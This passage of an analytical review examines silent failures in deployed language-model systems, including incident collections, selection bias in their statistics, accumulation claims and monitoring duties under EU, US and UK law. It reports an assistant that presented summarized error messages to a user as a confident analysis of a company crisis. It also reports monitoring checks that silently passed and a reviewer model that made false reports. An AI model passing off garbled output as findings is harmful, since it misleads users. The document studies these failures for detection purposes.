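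In one case, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and the program stored the error messages where it should have stored findings from the user's notes. A language model then summarized the error messages as if they were findings, producing a confident analysis of a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. The assistant sent this to the user as a routine report. Every test still passed. The most important repair was to send diagnostic messages to a separate channel.

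The longest failure lasted 60 days. Backups to an external disk kept failing because macOS denied the backup program access. macOS also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate. They returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal.

Wu estimates that people reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the failures, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or that a daily analysis had not arrived. The figure is not an exact count, and the paper describes the shares of two other channels only as "high" and "rising". If it represents 15 of the 22 incidents, the true share could be anywhere from 47% to 84% because of sampling error alone. Wu acknowledges that the operator may have been unusually attentive.

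Reading the output works well for catching a single message that is visibly wrong or missing, but it would be a poor way to notice that errors had risen from 10% to 12% of answers, or that one group of users was getting worse service. Most of Wu's incidents were broken connections between programs, so they provide little evidence of how people discover gradual losses of accuracy.

Wu also writes that silent failures took 10 to 100 times as long to detect as to repair, again reporting this from experience without a table of times. If this is right, operators should put most of their effort into detection. For a failure that takes ten days to detect and one day to repair, halving the repair time shortens the failure by only 5%, while halving the detection time shortens it by 45%.

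Checks can fail silently as well. For months, 67 of the system's rule checks ran empty code and always passed, because the program looked for their instructions in the wrong field. Wu found this after deliberately breaking a rule to test a new check, which failed to react. Operators of other systems could test a monitor in the same way, by occasionally feeding it some bad answers from one slice and seeing whether the alarm goes off.

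Wu later added a language model that reviews the previous day's output. It found real problems, including an invented claim. It also had faults, one of which led it to report wrongly that a text had been cut off.

### Two broader collections

*Failure Atlas*, by Pandey and Singh, catalogs failures in gateways, the programs that pass requests to several companies' language models. It sorts failures by where in the system they begin and by whether they are *loud*, meaning that ordinary monitoring shows an error, or *silent*, meaning that it doesn't. It has only five entries, two of them silent. Three entries come from public bug reports and two from the researchers' own stress tests.

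The loss of conversation turns described at the start is one of the silent failures. It occurred in the researchers' test software, not in a service with customers, and depended heavily on load. The system preserved nearly all of the context with five simultaneous conversations, but only about 28% with 100.

The other failure affected models that use two tools at once. The model's instructions arrive in pieces, each numbered to show which tool it belongs to. A gateway gave every piece the number zero, so the receiving program joined the instructions for both tools into one unusable text. The error appeared only on the next turn and looked like a network problem.

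Pandey and Singh's five cases cannot establish their conclusion that the most serious failures are silent, and one of the loud failures permanently blocked customers' access. They also searched the bug reports for phrases such as "malformed JSON" and "connection timeout", which tends to find failures that have already produced a visible symptom.

The rules for inclusion required a specific fault with a fully explained mechanism. Dozens of candidates did not qualify, and the category for changes in model behavior remained empty. A general complaint that a model had become worse could not qualify, even if true.

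Bajaj took cases from court documents, regulators, academic papers, company reports and the press. Her collection has 50 incidents, but 14 are composites that she built from anonymized company experience. The table covers the 36 real cases. She counts a failure as silent if no alert fired and people discovered it through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

| Class of failure | Real cases | Silent | Median time to detection (hours) |
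|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 8 | 72 |
| Integration with other software | 10 | 4 | 48 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 | 720 |
| Model drift | 4 | 2 | 120 |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Operations | 0 | – | – |

In total, 19 of the 36 cases (53%) were silent. Failures in the evaluation class are silent by definition because the measuring system itself has failed. Without them, 14 of 31 cases (45%) were silent. The operations class has no real cases, although the abstract describes such failures as always silent.

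An independent engineer classified 20 of the incidents and agreed with Bajaj on every one. But the engineer received only the definitions of the six classes, so their agreement does not test her judgments about which failures were silent. Some of the cases are also a poor fit. Her sources include the inquiry into Horizon, the British Post Office accounting software that led to more than 700 wrongful prosecutions. Horizon dates from 1999 and was conventional software, not AI.

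### Why no collection gives a failure rate

Silent failures make up 100% of Wu's collection, 40% of Pandey and Singh's and 53% of Bajaj's. These figures mainly reflect how each collection was put together. Wu accepted only silent failures, and Bajaj relied on sources that mostly record serious harm.

Suppose a company's engineers introduce 1,000 faults in a year. Tests catch 900 before release, alarms catch 60 more, users notice 30 and nobody notices the last 10. A collection of silent failures would contain only the 30 that users noticed. Someone who saw only this collection would conclude that users catch every fault and tests catch none, although tests caught 90% of them. The collection would be the same if another 1,000 faults had gone unnoticed.

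This affects one of Wu's main findings. Wu found that the existing rule checks could not have prevented any of the first 15 incidents, though they had given partial warning in two. A result near zero was almost certain, because a problem that the checks had stopped would never have become an incident. Wu also judged that, in 13 of the 15 cases, checks added afterwards would block at least half of a similar failure. That is an assessment by the people who wrote the checks, not a count of failures blocked.

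Collections also contain too few failures that take a long time to discover. Suppose two kinds of fault are equally common and start at random times during an eight-week study. Each kind has a constant daily chance of being discovered, and discovery takes a week on average for the first kind and six months for the second. By the end of the study, people will have found about 88% of the first kind and 14% of the second. The collection would contain about six quickly discovered faults for every slow one, and its average detection time would be much shorter than the true average.

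Operators can estimate the error rate better by checking a random sample of outputs than by relying on complaints. If reviewers find 10 unreported errors in 500 outputs, the rate of unreported errors is about 2%, give or take 1.2 percentage points. This still misses errors that the reviewers cannot recognize. A small group of users or inputs also needs its own sample, because too few of its outputs would appear in the overall one.

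Operators can also estimate roughly how many faults remain hidden by comparing two independent searches. If users report 30 faults, an audit finds 20, and 10 appear on both lists, the audit found a third of the faults that users reported. If it also found a third of all faults, there are about 60 in total, of which 20 are still unknown. Both searches tend to find the most obvious faults, so the true total is probably higher.

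### Do small deviations add up?

Although collections cannot provide rates, they can test claims about how failures happen. Liu (2026), in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, claims that no silent failure is instant. In Liu's account, each one is a sum of small deviations,

observable error = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ,

where every δ is too small to trigger a check. If this were generally true, stricter checks on single steps would be of limited use, and operators would have to track the running total.

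Liu reports over 40,000 trials, in four series of about 10,000 each. As described, none of them compared individual deviations with a check's threshold.

- In the relay trials, one agent passed information to another. Between 86% and 96% of the key points survived, depending on the task.
- In the concurrency trials, several agents used the same data at once. When two agents wrote at the same time, they corrupted the data in 72% of trials, and with ten agents the figure was 98%.
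- In the recovery trials, agents without a safeguard always failed to restore an earlier state.
- In the trials with ordinary computer tasks, every group produced correct files, but the quality score was 0.90 without Liu's safeguards and 1.00 with all of them.

A check might be able to detect the loss of a tenth of a message. Liu's own protocol, which makes the receiver confirm what it has understood, raised the share of surviving points to 100%. The corrupted data came from simultaneous writes, a familiar software fault that can corrupt data in one step.

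The closest evidence for accumulation is a table of data consistency in chains of different lengths. Consistency was 100% with direct access, 87.4% after two hops, 51.8% after five and 23.5% after ten. This fits the compounding formula for long tasks, with a loss of roughly 13% to 16% at each additional hop. Errors can therefore build up along a chain, but the loss at each hop here is large. Liu also reports that agents' adherence to rules fell from 94% in the first ten sessions to 61% in sessions 180 to 200. If the measurements are sound, the decline is real, but it does not show whether the agents made many tiny deviations or a growing number of plain mistakes.

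To test the claim, a researcher would need a check with a known threshold and a record showing that the deviation at every step stayed below that threshold while the total passed the point of failure. The total also depends on the direction of the deviations. A hundred equal deviations in the same direction add up to 100 times one deviation, but if their directions are random, the total is typically only about ten times one deviation. Liu asserts that errors accumulate rather than cancel.

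The paper goes on to propose a law in which disorder S grows exponentially with the number of rounds t:

S(t) = S₀ · e^(αt).

The text gives α as 0.0046 per round for a system of five agents, so disorder doubles about every 150 rounds. A chart in the same paper uses 0.040 for unprotected agents, which means doubling every 17 rounds. The law also cannot hold for long, because Liu defines S as a weighted average of three quantities between 0 and 1, so S can never exceed 1. Starting from 0.1, S would reach 1 after about 500 rounds at the lower rate and 58 at the higher one.

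One incident in Wu's collection shows that a single action can cause a silent failure instantly. An agent wrote a note saying that its task was complete and happened to save it under a file name with a special meaning. From then on, the model answered every message with a code that the software removed before delivery, so users got no replies for 13 hours. Wu found that nearly every incident had a specific trigger, a design flaw that spread the damage and something that hid it.

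### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale. Under Article 72, a supplier must collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Organizations that use the system must monitor its operation according to the supplier's instructions.

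Article 72 does not explicitly require separate figures for each slice, but Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the system's accuracy both overall and for the specific groups of people it is meant for. A regulator could argue that a supplier must measure accuracy for those groups again to show that the system still complies. But the Act does not explicitly require this, and those groups would not include slices like long conversations or one type of server.

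Suppliers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. A failure that nobody notices never starts that clock.

An amendment to the Act gives suppliers more time to prepare for the duties on high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

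In the United States, the FDA lets medical device makers agree on some future changes in advance. *From scanner to scalpel* explains that these predetermined change control plans specify the changes and how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them. Such a plan addresses updates like those that caused trouble at Anthropic and OpenAI, but it does not require a hospital to measure how an unchanged model performs in each group of patients. The paper also notes that many health systems leave important decisions about validation and oversight to individual organizations.

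*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* says the FDA's frameworks increasingly emphasize monitoring after deployment. Its list of things to track, which includes subgroup performance, is a recommendation, and Agyei warns readers not to mistake a proposed framework for existing legal duties.

In September 2026, Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published recommendations for a future framework for regulating AI in healthcare in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). In *Sharp focus*, Harvey (2026) writes that the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use that year. He expects this to help patients only if governments enforce the monitoring and somebody pays for it. Measuring small groups separately would add to the cost.
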